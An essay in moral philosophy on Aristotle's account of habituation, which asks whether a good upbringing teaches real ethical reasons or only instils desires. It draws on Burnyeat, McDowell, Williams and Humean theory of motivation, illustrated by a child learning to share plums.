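# Aristotelian habituation and second nature: whether upbringing teaches ethical reasons or only instils motives

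## The question: can upbringing teach reasons, or only instil desires?

Habituation (in Greek, *ethismos*) forms a person's character through repeated, guided practice in acting and feeling in certain ways. The idea comes from Aristotle (384–322 BCE), who held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just acts, and that they begin doing them long before they can explain what makes the acts just. Philosophers disagree about what habituation produces. Some hold that a good upbringing teaches a child something true about what there is reason to do. Others hold that it gives her new desires, and that the talk of reasons comes afterwards. The dispute is partly about what moves people to act, and partly about whether ethical knowledge exists and how anyone could acquire it.

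### The child who learns to share

A four-year-old girl has a bag of plums, and her cousin has none. Her parents make her share some, which she does grudgingly, and they praise her for it. They keep doing this, and over some years she stops complaining. At thirty she shares gladly without being asked, and if a friend asks why, she says that it is just. The example expands on a remark by the classical scholar Myles Burnyeat. In *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980), he says that a person with the right upbringing can say she has learned that sharing is just, and mean more by it than someone who only heard it from a teacher and believed it.

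On one account, the training made her responsive to a reason for sharing that already existed when she was four, though she could not yet appreciate it. Perhaps the reason was that her cousin had as good a claim to the plums as she had. When she now says that sharing is just, she reports what she has come to see. On the rival account, praise and repetition left her with a liking for sharing and an unease at keeping everything for herself, and "it is just" is how she describes what she likes. Her parents' actions would then be enough to explain why she wants to share, without appeal to any reason for sharing.

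Both answers are consistent with a woman wanting to share because of her upbringing. They differ about what would be true of her if she had been the same at birth but her parents had taught her to hold on to what she has. If upbringing teaches reasons, she would be failing to notice a reason to share. If it only instils desires, she would want different things, and other people might dislike her for it, but there would be no reason she had failed to notice.

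In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) writes that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement that situations impose on behaviour, and that one might call this a perceptual capacity. He then sets out the objection that talk of perceiving a requirement projects human purposes onto the world, because how my will is disposed is a fact about me, whereas a capacity for knowledge lets me learn how things are independently of my will. In the plums example, the objection is that the woman perceives only that her cousin has none, and that the pull towards sharing comes from her.

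The objector cannot win just by showing that training caused her outlook, as learning to read illustrates. At four the girl also saw only marks on a page, and adults drilled and praised her until she could see the words that had been there all along. Much the same methods could have given her a lifelong loyalty to a football club, but nobody thinks they would have shown her the club's merits. Drill and praise can produce either a skill that gets something right or a taste that has nothing to get right.

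In *Moral Literacy*, Barbara Herman (1997) compares learning morality to learning to read. Literacy has to be deliberately taught, unlike bodily growth, or speech, which develops naturally from living among others. Being literate also means being able to use what one knows, so someone who can name and date the great operas but cannot hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. Herman defines moral literacy as a basic, learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge in judging and acting. She also makes clear that parents pass on faults, and that some of the values children grow up into derive from unjust institutions.

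The comparison with reading only refutes a bad argument for the rival answer. A reader who doubts what a page says can ask the writer, or someone who learned to read elsewhere. Part of the dispute is whether a person who doubts what her upbringing taught her has any comparable way to check.

### Meno's question

Plato's dialogue *Meno*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* dates to about 385 BCE, opens with an early version of the problem. Meno, a visitor to Athens from Thessaly, asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught, or comes by practice, or, if neither, whether people have it by nature or in some other way. Socrates answers that he cannot say how anyone gets virtue, because he does not know what it is. Meno thinks it is easy to say what virtue is. A man's virtue is to manage the affairs of his city, helping his friends and harming his enemies. A woman's is to run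 the house well, and there are others for children, old men and slaves. Socrates complains that he asked for one virtue and has been given a swarm of them.

He has some reason to insist on taking the questions in that order. If virtue is a kind of knowledge, the girl's parents were her teachers, though unusual ones, since they need not have explained anything. If virtue is a set of trained wants, what they did was more like training a dog. Burnyeat deliberately reverses the order, asking how Aristotle thinks people acquire virtue to find out what he thinks it is.

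Socrates held that virtue is knowledge, a doctrine commonly called Socratic intellectualism. If knowing what justice requires is enough to make a person just, then, surprisingly, whoever acts unjustly must be ignorant of something and does not do wrong willingly, at least not under that description. McDowell offers a preliminary argument that makes the doctrine look less odd. A kind person acts kindly because the situation calls for it, so she must be aware that it does. This awareness must also be her whole reason, because if she needed a further inducement, such as a good reputation, her act would not be an act of kindness. Her sensitivity to what situations require therefore fully explains her kind acts. A virtue is the state that explains the acts that manifest it, so kindness is this sensitivity, which is a form of knowledge because it is reliable.

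McDowell sees that incontinence, Aristotle's word for failing to act rightly despite knowing better, is an obvious problem for this view. Suppose the woman has a brother with the same upbringing, who agrees that he ought to share the plums but eats them himself. If they see exactly the same thing and only she acts, she must have something he lacks, presumably a desire. Anyone who wants to keep the Socratic identification has to say that the brother does not see quite what she sees.

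According to Burnyeat, Aristotle thought that Socrates had overlooked how people begin, and replied by stressing the gradual development of good habits of feeling. Of Meno's options, this sounds most like practice, though Aristotle also says that the virtues come about in us "neither by nature nor apart from nature" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle*). It is harder to say what practice changes in the child. The same entry rejects the suggestion that her parents' approval simply comes to outweigh her own impulse, on the ground that approval alone would have no lasting value.

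Robin Smith (1988) points out in *Moral and Scientific Education in Aristotle* that habituation works on a non-rational element of the soul, so it might seem to teach nothing. Burnyeat argues that it does teach. By doing noble and just acts, a learner comes to know for herself that they are noble and just ("the that", in Aristotle's phrase), although she does not yet understand why ("the because").

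### Reasons, motives and the Humean theory

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moves the agent. A motive is any state of a person that moves her to act, even if nothing favours the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, most contemporary philosophers start from roughly this distinction, although their "motivating reasons" are narrower than motives. A motivating reason is something the agent takes to favour what she does. A child who shares because she craves a smile from her mother has a motive, but she may not take anything to favour sharing.

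A person can have a normative reason to do something without being moved by it, and can be moved to do something without having a normative reason. If the cousin's claim to the plums was a normative reason when the girl was four, it did not move her, since she gave them up for peace or praise. Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) gives an example of the opposite case, in which a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. He has a motive for mixing it with tonic and drinking it, and that motive explains his action if he goes ahead, but nothing favours his drinking it.

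David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions". Neil Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009) turns this into two exact claims. The first is that action requires a desire, and requires no mental state other than a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The second is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among the premises. Suppose the girl wants her cousin to play with her and works out that he will if she gives him some plums. She now wants to give him some, but this desire derives from her earlier one. According to the theory, she could not reason from beliefs alone, such as that he has no plums and that equal shares are fair, to a new basic desire, which here would be a desire to share for its own sake that did not derive from any earlier desire.

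The theory restricts only what reasoning can do. Praise, repetition or a blow to the head may still produce a basic desire. A Humean can therefore accept everything in the story of the plums, but will add that if the girl acquired a basic desire to share, she did not reason her way to it from belief. Sinhababu makes the claim only about human beings, not every possible agent, so evidence about how people deliberate and feel can count for or against it.

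Sinhababu borrows a puzzle from Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* that shows what is at stake in the woman's remark that sharing is just. The puzzle has three claims. The first is that her remark expresses a belief, and the second is that a moral judgment of this kind can move her by itself. The third, which follows from the Humean theory, is that no belief can do this. The three claims can't all be true unless there are no moral judgments. Those who think that training reveals reasons are usually reluctant to give up either of the first two. Their opponents can say that she is moved by a desire her upbringing instilled.

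A person's pleasure in sharing does not show whether her upbringing taught her reasons or only instilled desires. Burnyeat treats enjoying just acts for what they are as part of coming to appreciate their value. But Sinhababu's account of desire predicts the same pleasure. On his account, people are pleased when something they desire comes within reach, and they notice whatever they associate with it, as a hungry man who walks into a kitchen notices the pie. A woman with a strong desire to share will therefore enjoy sharing and be quick to notice who has gone without. To an observer, this looks much like a trained sensitivity to what the situation requires.

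### Internal and external reasons

The Humean theory is about what moves people, and does not by itself settle what they have reason to do. A philosopher could accept Sinhababu's psychology and still insist that the girl had a reason to share before she had any desire to. Her training would then have supplied the desire she needed to act on that reason. Williams's paper bears on this question because it distinguishes two ways of understanding the statement that someone has a reason to do something.

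On the internal reading, the statement is true only if the agent could decide on the act by deliberating soundly from the motivations she already has. Williams calls these motivations, taken together, her "subjective motivational set". The set includes desires, dispositions of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and projects, none of which need be selfish. Deliberation includes finding means to ends, working out how to fit several aims together, and imagining an outcome vividly enough to lose the wish for it. If the girl is fond of her cousin, and a little thought about how he feels would lead her from that fondness to giving him some plums, she has an internal reason to do so even if the thought has never occurred to her.

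On the external reading, the statement can be true even if no such deliberation would get her there. Williams takes his example from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. His family might say that there is a reason for him to join, and they would not take this back if they learned that about him. Williams thinks it very plausible that all external reason statements are false. He argues that for one to be true of Owen, Owen must be able to acquire the motivation to enlist by deliberating correctly, but the example assumes that none of his existing motivations could lead him to it.

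This complicates the choice between revealing a reason and causing a want. If the girl was already fond of her cousin, Williams can agree that training brought her to respond to a reason she already had. If nothing in her led towards sharing, he must say she had no reason to share at four. Yet she may well have one at thirty, because her motivational set now includes a sense of fairness from which she can deliberate. In that case, her upbringing gave her a reason by giving her a motive. Williams ends the paper by asking whether it is rational for a society to bring people up with motivations of this kind. He answers that it is, so far as the question makes sense, and that people who have a sense of fairness have reason to encourage it in others.

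Between 1978 and 1998, McDowell developed the view that a good upbringing gives people a second nature, a set of acquired ways of seeing, feeling and acting that now come naturally. This makes them responsive to reasons they already had. Susana Cadilha, a critic of the view, quotes his statement in *Mind and World* (1994) that ethics involves requirements of reason that are "there whether we know it or not" (*An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, 2019). She illustrates it with a passer-by who drops a wallet. A man without a proper upbringing may be unable to see why he should give it back, and perhaps no argument could make him see it. McDowell holds that he has a reason to return it anyway. Williams could call the man selfish or inconsiderate, and could say that things would be better if he returned the wallet, but not that he has a reason to.

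## Aristotle on how character is formed

At the start of Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle divides virtue into two kinds (1103a14–18, trans. W. D. Ross, 1908). Intellectual virtue arises and grows mainly through teaching, so it requires experience and time. Moral virtue comes from habit, and he thinks its Greek name reflects this, since *ēthikē* ("moral") is a slight variation on *ethos* ("habit").

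Cochran (2020), in *Aristotle's Notion of Teaching and Its Role in His Theory*, argues that teaching, for Aristotle, cultivates only the intellectual virtues, and that several prominent interpreters are wrong to think habituation must include some teaching. But he also argues that Aristotle uses "teaching" in a demanding sense, in which the student has to end up with true, well-reasoned accounts that rest on the first principles of a subject. Young children don't get that from their upbringing, though they might still learn something less, as Burnyeat claims they do.

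### Practice and the crafts

Aristotle's first argument is that nothing can form a habit contrary to its nature. A stone naturally falls, and nobody could train it to rise by throwing it into the air ten thousand times (1103a20–22). If children grabbed by nature in the way that stones fall, the girl's parents could not train her to stop. Yet nature does not make her just either, or she would not have needed their training. Aristotle concludes that the virtues arise neither by nature nor against it. Nature makes people able to receive the virtues, and habit completes that ability (1103a24–26).

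He then contrasts the virtues with the senses. People have sight before they use it and don't acquire it by looking often, whereas they acquire the virtues, like the crafts, by first exercising them. Men become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and in the same way they become just by doing just acts (1103a26–b2).

Practice can also go badly. Playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones, which is why learners need a teacher (1103b6–13). How the learner feels while she practises also matters. Facing danger makes some people brave and others cowardly, depending on whether they get used to feeling confidence or fear (1103b16–17). If the girl's parents let her hand over only the bruised plums, or let her sulk for an hour each time, she isn't practising justice. Aristotle says that the habits people form from childhood make "all the difference" (1103b25).

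Aristotle uses the comparison with crafts only to show that an ability comes after exercise and depends on how well the exercise is done. The comparison seems to favour the view that upbringing reveals reasons, because there were better and worse ways to build a wall before the apprentice began, and practice makes him better at building them. But practice can also instil a motive without revealing a reason, as it can with loyalty to a football club.

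Aristotle distinguishes virtue more clearly from a mere taste in II.2, where he denies that any set of precepts could tell people exactly what to do in particular circumstances. They must consider for themselves what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do (1104a5–10). So the girl's parents can't be aiming only to instil the rule "give half away". Half would be the wrong amount if her cousin had missed lunch, or if he had just eaten a bagful of his own. Whatever she gains from the training has to guide her in situations her parents never rehearsed, and a simple liking for giving things away would not do that.

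### Pleasure and pain

In II.3, Aristotle gives a test of whether the practice has worked. He says we should take the pleasure or pain a person feels in acting as a sign of her character (1104b3–8). A man who abstains from bodily pleasures and enjoys abstaining is temperate, while one who abstains but is annoyed about it is self-indulgent. The standard for courage is easier to meet, since a brave man need not enjoy standing his ground as long as it does not pain him. By this test, the girl is not yet just at four, because she shares grudgingly, but she is just at thirty.

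Aristotle is harsh here on the people in between, but in Book 7 of the same work he recognizes the self-controlled person, who stands by his resolutions better than most people can. At nine, the girl wants all the plums but still gives half away, so she is more like him than like a glutton. She is still learning, but she has made progress since she was four.

The training also works on pleasure and pain. Pleasure leads people to do bad things, and pain keeps them from doing noble ones (1104b9–11). "Noble" is the usual translation of *kalon*, what is fine or admirable in an act. Punishment works through pain, as a kind of cure by opposites (1104b16–18). The love of pleasure grows up with everyone from infancy, so it is hard to get rid of (1105a1–3). Parents who praise the girl for sharing, and send her from the table for grabbing, are using the pleasure and pain that already motivate her.

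The account so far could also describe training a dog, except that Aristotle keeps adding the word "ought". He credits Plato with the idea that the right education brings people up to feel pleasure and pain at the things they ought (1104b11–13). He also objects that thinkers who defined the virtues as states of freedom from feeling left out "as one ought" and "when one ought" (1104b24–26). He assumes that a feeling can be right or wrong. The woman's unease at keeping everything would fit her situation, whereas her rage at age four over three lost plums did not. Anyone who thinks that upbringing reveals reasons will want to say the same. But Aristotle does not argue in II.3 that there is such a standard for feelings, so the chapter gives a sceptic no reason to change her mind.

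The test is also hard to apply. Aristotle lists three objects of choice, the noble, the advantageous and the pleasant, and notes that the first two also appear pleasant (1104b30–1105a1). The girl might be glad to share because her mother smiles at her, because her cousin will lend her his kite, or because sharing is a fine thing to do, and she would look equally cheerful in each case. Aristotle requires the temperate man to delight in the very fact that he is abstaining, so it matters what the girl is enjoying, and a parent watching her may not be able to tell.

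### Must she be just already?

In Nicomachean Ethics II.4, Aristotle raises a puzzle about his own claim that people become just by doing just acts (1105a17–21). Someone who does just acts would seem to be just already, as someone who writes grammatically or plays musically already knows grammar or music. If so, a learner who is not yet just cannot do the just acts she needs to practise, and one who can do them is already just and doesn't need the practice.

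The puzzle depends on the assumption that only a just person can do a just act. Aristotle first replies that the matching assumption fails even for grammar, a word that in Greek covers reading and writing generally. A person can produce something grammatical by chance or at someone else's suggestion (1105a22–23). A boy who writes a word while his sister calls out the letters may spell it correctly, but he is literate only when he writes it from his own knowledge. Likewise, the girl who gives her cousin three of her six plums because her mother told her to has given a fair share, though her mother judged what was fair.

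This would be enough to solve the puzzle, but Aristotle adds that virtue demands more than craft does (1105a26–b5). The goodness of a craft's product lies in the product itself, so a wall can be sound even if the builder was thinking only of his wages. To act justly, however, a person must not only do the right kind of act but also be in a certain condition when she does it. She must have knowledge, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character.

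At four the girl may have a little of the knowledge. She knows that she is giving plums away, and she has heard her parents call this fair. She does not choose to share for its own sake, since she wants praise or wants to avoid trouble. Her character isn't firm either, and she would stop sharing if her parents left the room. By thirty she satisfies all three conditions. She knows what she is doing, she does it because it is just, and she still does it when she is in a bad mood or the plums are expensive.

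For Aristotle, an act is just when it is the kind of act a just person would do, but a person is just only if she also does it as just people do it (1105b5–9). A learner can therefore do just acts before she is a just person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the stronger claim that, for Aristotle, no action is just because of any quality in itself and the goodness is only ever in the doer. That seems too strong, because if sharing under instruction were not a just act at all, the girl would have no just acts to practise, and the puzzle would return.

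Aristotle says in the same passage that knowledge, the only one of the three conditions that crafts require, has "little or no weight" in the possession of virtue. This is surprising, because he later insists that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, the intellectual excellence by which a person sees what a situation calls for and understands why. Perhaps the knowledge he plays down in II.4 is only the sort that a person can have and ignore, such as knowing that the rule is to share. The end of the chapter supports this reading, since he complains there that most people take refuge in theory and expect it to make them good, like patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then do nothing he orders (1105b12–18).

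### From the outward act to the right motive

The distinction between just acts and just agents shows that the girl can share before she is just, but not that sharing will make her just. For that, Aristotle relies on a single clause, where he says that the conditions other than knowledge result from often doing just and temperate acts (1105b4–5). One can see how repetition might produce firmness, but it is much less clear how it could produce the right motive.

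Aristotle's own principle that states of character arise out of like activities (II.1, 1103b21–22) makes the difficulty worse. Sharing for praise and sharing for its own sake look alike from outside, but they differ in the one respect that matters for virtue. Ten years of sharing for praise ought therefore to make the girl extremely reliable at sharing for praise. Someone who thinks that upbringing only instils desires can easily explain why those years might do more. The pleasure of being praised becomes attached to the sharing, and in the end she wants to share even when nobody is looking. This explanation is consistent with II.4.

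Makin (2013), in *Aristotelian Habits*, argues that the kind of practice that produces virtue may start out externally driven, but at some stage the learner has to make her own decisions. Makin compares this to learning chess, which requires playing to win. Someone who moves the pieces only to reproduce openings from a book or to impress his teacher will not learn to play. Similarly, a sullen parent who changes nappies exactly as he is told, with no interest in the project, does not become a better parent by repeating it.

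This requirement raises a problem for learners. A decision (*prohairesis*, the choosing that II.4 demands) combines a wish for some end with deliberation about how to reach it. A builder who wants to build a house well works out that the roof needs strong walls and that the walls need a certain mortar, and so decides to mix sand and cement in a certain proportion. Nobody can deliberate about how to do something he knows he will fail to do. A general who knows that an advance will lose the battle cannot decide to order it by working out how to win. So a learner who knows that she will not be acting well cannot be carrying out a decision to act well. Yet learners do fall short, and it seems that they often know it, and they still have to practise making such decisions to become good.

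Makin's solution is that learners mostly do not know they are falling short, so they can sincerely decide to act well. He finds some support in Aristotle's account of magnanimity, a virtue that includes an accurate awareness of one's own excellence and that Aristotle considers rare. On this view, the girl at twelve, dividing the plums without being told to, has to believe that she is really being fair, though she may be giving her favourite cousin a little extra without noticing.

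Makin is mainly interested in later stages of moral development, when people reflect on how they are doing, and his argument helps more with those stages than with the four-year-old. It shows that she must at some point start trying to be fair, and how she could try in earnest while still bad at it. But trying to be fair already requires her to want fairness as an end, as the builder wants a good house. Aristotle does not explain in II.4 how she passed from wanting praise to wanting fairness in this way.

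### Natural virtue and practical wisdom

Suppose the girl has a friend who never needed the training because he has always been generous. Aristotle discusses such children in *Book 6* (VI.13, 1144b1–14). He says people seem to be just, brave or fitted for self-control from birth, and he calls this natural virtue. Wild animals have it too. Without understanding it does harm, as a strong body that moves without sight may stumble badly. The friend gives his plums to the first boy who asks, who has already finished a bag of his own, and a quiet cousin gets nothing. A stronger impulse to give would make the friend hand over the plums faster, but it would not help him choose who should get them.

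Aristotle says that if someone with natural virtue acquires understanding, by which he means practical wisdom, his state will still be like what it was, but it will now be virtue in the strict sense. He thinks Socrates was right that the virtues imply practical wisdom but wrong that they are all forms of it (1144b17–21). Nobody can be good in the strict sense without practical wisdom, or practically wise without moral virtue (1144b30–32). A child can be naturally generous and naturally timid at once, but a person who has practical wisdom has all the virtues (1144b34–1145a2).

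This looks like another circle, because if each requires the other, it is hard to see how anyone could acquire either first. The obvious solution is that people begin with imperfect versions of both, which improve together. At seven the girl is fairly willing to share, and she thinks fairness means that everyone gets the same number. Then a hungry cousin arrives late, and her father asks her whether the same number is fair today. Her idea of fairness improves a little, and next time she is willing to share accordingly. Aristotle does not spell this out, nor does he say where to place a child who has good training but no practical wisdom. She has more than the temperament she was born with but less than virtue in the strict sense, and VI.13 names nothing between the two.

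The comparison with sight fits the view that training reveals reasons, since objects exist before anyone can see them. But Aristotle closes the discussion by saying that virtue determines the goal and practical wisdom makes people do what leads to it (1145a4–6). This can suggest a Humean view, on which the intellect only finds means to ends that training has already fixed. Interpreters disagree about how large a role Aristotle gives to each.

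### Habit as a kind of nature

Firmness was one of the conditions in II.4, and in Book VII Aristotle explains in passing why habits are so stable, while asking which people who lack self-control are easiest to cure (1152a27–33). Those who lack it through habituation are easier to cure than those who lack it by nature, because habit is easier to change than nature. But habit is still hard to change, because it is like nature. Aristotle quotes the poet Evenus, who calls habit a long practice that "becomes men's nature in the end".

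The later phrase "second nature" fits the passage well, although Aristotle says only that habit is like nature. Evenus says that it becomes nature. The habits Aristotle has in mind here are bad ones. A child whose uncle taught him to steal plums from a market stall will find stealing easy and natural too, and will be just as hard to change, so being second nature to someone is no evidence that a way of acting is right.

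Talk of habituation can make virtue itself sound like a habit. Aristotle calls virtue a *hexis*, a settled disposition, which some translators have rendered as "habit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on his ethics treats this as nearly the opposite of the truth. A *hexis* is an active condition, in which a person holds herself steady and ready to act, whereas people slip into habits without noticing. The entry illustrates habit with a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students trained him to lecture from one corner of the room by smiling and nodding whenever he moved towards it. If the girl had come to share in the same way that Skinner came to stand in that corner, her upbringing would have taught her nothing.

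The same entry proposes an answer to the problem of motive in II.4. Small children are already in the habit of giving in to every impulse. By making the girl share, her parents set up a second habit, just as mindless, which cancels the first. Once neither habit controls her, she can use her own powers to see an end, think about means and choose, and nobody has to supply the right motive. If this is correct, the training only removes what was stopping her from responding to reasons.

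### Why argument is not enough

In *Nicomachean Ethics* X.9, Aristotle gives upbringing a larger role than the proposal allows. He says that some people think we become good by nature, others by habit and others by teaching (1179b20–21). Book VII of the *Politics* has almost the same list, with reason in place of teaching. Nature's part does not depend on us. Teaching does not work on everyone, because habits must first have cultivated the student's soul "for noble joy and noble hatred", like earth that is to nourish the seed (1179b23–26). A student who could only control her impulses would not be ready, because she must also enjoy and hate the right things. Her training must therefore have given her new likes and dislikes, as well as curbing those she already had.

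Aristotle says that arguments would have earned great rewards if they were enough to make people good (1179b4–6). They can encourage a young person who already loves what is noble, but they are useless with the majority, who live by their emotions and avoid doing wrong from fear of punishment rather than from shame. Someone who lives by his emotions will not hear an argument that dissuades him, "nor understand it if he does" (1179b27–28).

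The remark about understanding is some of the best evidence in these texts that Aristotle took upbringing to give people a grasp of something. He says that the untrained have no concept of what is noble and truly pleasant, because they have never tasted it (1179b15). If they merely wanted the wrong things, we would expect them to understand a moral argument but not be moved by it. Suppose again that the girl's parents taught her to hold on to what she has, and that when she is thirty, someone tells her it would be a fine thing to share with her cousin. She knows what each word means, but on Aristotle's view she can't fully understand the claim, because she has never experienced the kind of pleasure it describes.

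This evidence isn't conclusive, because tasting something gives a person an idea of it and a liking for it at the same time. A Humean can reply that only the liking matters, and that without it an argument for sharing wouldn't move this woman however well she understood it. But Aristotle says that she also fails to understand the argument, which this reply doesn't explain. A Humean has to suppose either that Aristotle is exaggerating or that a person needs certain desires before she can have certain concepts.

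Aristotle wants laws to govern upbringing because so many people yield to force and not to argument (1179b31–1180a24). The young do not find a temperate life pleasant, so law should fix their nurture and occupations, which stop being painful once they are customary. Adults need laws too, because they have to keep practising. A father's orders are not powerful enough to compel. People also hate an individual who opposes their impulses, even when he is right, but they do not find the law burdensome in the same way. Aristotle describes the law as a rule that comes from a sort of practical wisdom and reason. In a well-governed city, then, a child's training is guided by the legislator's reasoning long before the child can do any of that reasoning herself. A citizen could obey good laws all her life without ever making that reasoning her own.

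Most cities neglected all this, and Aristotle allows that parents must then do what they can. Children start with a natural affection and a disposition to obey, so a father's words and habits have more force at home than laws have in the city (1180b3–7). Parents can also fit the training to the child, as a boxing instructor does not teach every pupil the same style (1180b9–11). The girl's parents, for example, know which cousin she is fond of and can begin with him.

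### Music and the city

At the start of Book VIII of the *Politics* (Benjamin Jowett's translation), Aristotle says that the legislator should attend above all to the education of the young, because practising virtue, like practising any art, requires previous training and habituation. He also argues that the city should mould its citizens to suit its form of government, since the character of democracy creates democracy and the character of oligarchy creates oligarchy. This second argument is awkward for anyone who hopes that upbringing reveals ethical reasons. Parents in a democracy might teach a girl that every child gets the same number of plums, while parents in an oligarchy might teach her that the child whose family owns the tree gets most of them. In either case, she would grow up content with the arrangement she was taught and quick to notice when someone departed from it.

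Aristotle doesn't think these upbringings are equally good. He adds that the better the character, the better the government, and in II.1 he says that a good constitution differs from a bad one in how well its legislators form the citizens' habits (1103b2–6). But he needs a way to tell which character is better that doesn't just repeat what a particular city has taught its children.

His most detailed example of early training is music. In *Politics* VIII.5 (reproduced in English on the website Classical Wisdom), he asks whether music has a nobler use than rest and amusement, and argues that it affects character. He says the songs of Olympus, a legendary musician, fill listeners with enthusiasm, which he calls an emotion of the ethical part of the soul. He also thinks that music contains likenesses of character, so a child can hear something like gentleness or courage in a tune.

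Brüllmann suggests in *Music Builds Character* that Aristotle's view of emotions helps explain why enjoying a gentle tune should make anyone a better person. For Aristotle, emotions can help or hinder people in doing the right thing, but feeling the right way is also part of behaving virtuously. On this reading, a girl who learns from a song to enjoy gentleness has already acquired a part of virtue, whether or not the song later makes her quicker to hand over the plums. Nobody has given her an argument, so she could not explain what is good about being gentle. But if she can tell the gentle tune from the fierce one, she has learned to recognise gentleness as well as to like it.

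## Burnyeat's reading of 1980: learning that an act is noble before learning why

In his 1980 chapter, Burnyeat argues that for Aristotle a child finds out that just acts are fine by learning to enjoy them, so the recognition and the enjoyment develop together rather than as separate results of the same upbringing. Much of the later debate about habituation starts from this chapter. Malcolm Schofield, in his British Academy memoir *Myles Burnyeat*, calls Burnyeat's studies of Aristotle's ethics classic.

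### Drill or judgment

In the nineteenth century, Sir Alexander Grant explained habituation in *The Ethics of Aristotle* in a way that leaves the learner very little to discover. On his account, people begin with a capacity that can develop either way, so the same child could become just or unjust. But each of her acts is definite, since she either shares the plums or keeps them. By the principle of habit, each act reacts on the capacity and tends to reproduce itself. Eventually the capacity becomes a *hexis*, which Grant describes as "a fixed tendency to a certain class of actions", and it will produce those actions unless circumstances prevent it.

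Accounts of this kind have a reputation for being mechanical, because nothing in the process seems to depend on what the learner thinks. That is not entirely fair to Grant, who says that a person differs from a machine in having a law "both in and for himself", and so is conscious of what guides him. But the process he describes could work the same way in a creature without that consciousness. Years of sharing would firmly establish the girl's tendency to share even if she never thought about it.

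Sorabji (1980), in *Aristotle on the Role of Intellect in Virtue*, a paper that first appeared in 1973–74, denies that habituation is mindless. The learner has to assess a situation and see what it requires, and practice trains her to like doing what she sees is required. As she meets more cases, her idea of what is required becomes more general, and she comes to like the general ideal too. For example, a girl who likes giving plums to a particular cousin at five comes to like fairness in general by fifteen.

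Sorabji's account allows for judgment, but what the learner sees can still be separated from what she likes. A Humean could agree that the girl sees that her cousin has no plums, and add that practice gave her a desire to do something about it. Burnyeat thinks that in learning to enjoy just acts she also learns something about them, which is harder for a Humean to accept.

Scholars still disagree about whether habituation involves reason. Hampson (2022), in *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos*, argues that it is misleading to call habituation non-rational. Harley, in *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, defends a "neo-mechanical" account against the "intellectualists", who think that habituation engages the rational part of the soul and teaches the learner to identify noble acts. Burnyeat is an intellectualist by that definition, although he begins his chapter by attacking intellectualism.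 He uses the word to mean a one-sided preoccupation with reasoning that leaves out most of a person's early moral development. He thinks children learn moral truths in those years, but mostly not by reasoning.

### What the beginner has to know

The textual case starts from *Nicomachean Ethics* I.4, where Aristotle says that people have to begin from what is familiar to them, which may differ from what is familiar without qualification. So they need a good upbringing before they can benefit from lectures on what is noble and just (1095b4–6). The starting point is "the that", and a person who grasps it clearly enough will not need "the because" as well.

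Aristotle uses the same pair of terms for scientific inquiry. In the *Posterior Analytics*, an astronomer who knows that the moon is in eclipse goes on to ask why, and the answer is that the earth is blocking the sun's light. He couldn't sensibly ask why if he didn't know that there was an eclipse. Someone who has never accepted that it is just to share is in a similar position when a lecturer offers to explain why.

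Aristotle then quotes verses by Hesiod that rank people by what they know. The best man knows everything for himself. A man who accepts sound advice is good too, but one who neither knows for himself nor takes to heart what others tell him is no good at all. Burnyeat supposes that Aristotle quotes these lines seriously. The man who knows for himself has "the because". He is practically wise and understands enough to work out what to do in varied circumstances. The man who takes good advice to heart learns "the that" and can profit from Aristotle's lectures, while the last man has neither "the that" nor "the because".

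Burnyeat follows the ancient commentators in taking "the that" to be knowledge that virtuous acts are noble or just. This reading fits Aristotle's remark in I.3 that his lectures start from the actions of life and require some experience of them. It also fits the subject of the lectures, which is what is noble and just.

Burnyeat emphasizes particular acts in particular circumstances. The girl needs to know that giving her cousin half the plums is fair today, though it might not be tomorrow. Since no precept covers such differences, she needs an educated perception to notice them. Burnyeat adds that this is only a matter of emphasis. Parents often give moral advice in general terms, and a young person may need a little argument to see the limits of that advice. She acquires a general evaluative attitude from many scattered cases, and no set of precepts could replace it.

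A Humean might reply that a general evaluative attitude is just a complicated desire. Burnyeat gets some support from I.4, where Aristotle treats "the that" as something for the lectures to explain. If the girl had only come to like sharing, a lecturer could explain why she liked it, perhaps by describing her parents. But Aristotle's lectures are about why certain acts are noble and just. Smith says that the lectures start from a collection of knowledge, and that habits of behaviour that merely happen to agree with right reason would not be enough.

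### Habituation as a way of grasping something

I.4 shows at most that a student needs "the that" and must have good habits to have it. Perhaps good habits only keep her calm enough to learn it in some other way. Burnyeat finds a stronger claim in I.7, where Aristotle says that people should not demand an explanation in every case. Sometimes it is enough to establish "the that" properly, as with starting points. He adds that some starting points "are seen by induction, some by perception, some by a certain habituation", and others in other ways (1098b3–4).

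Habituation appears in this list beside induction and perception, two ordinary ways of finding things out. In the ancient commentators' examples, people learn by induction that all men breathe and by perception that fire is hot. If habituation only produced wants, it would be odd to list it among the ways people see starting points. The list is probably the best single piece of textual evidence for Burnyeat's view.

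The passage does not settle the matter alone, because Aristotle does not say which starting points people grasp by habituation. It comes just after his outline definition of happiness, or the human good, and the "that" he has in mind there is this very general definition. Burnyeat acknowledges this and concludes that "the that" can cover general truths as well as particular ones. He then uses I.4 to identify the starting points learned by habituation as truths about what is noble and just. This is a natural way to combine the two chapters, but it is an inference.

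On this reading, the girl needs her parents to tell her that sharing is just, which she at first takes on trust. She also needs them to guide what she does, so that by sharing she comes to know for herself that it is just, though she cannot yet say why. Burnyeat says that she has then made the judgment her own and that it has become second nature to her. She still has none of the virtues strictly speaking, since they require practical wisdom.

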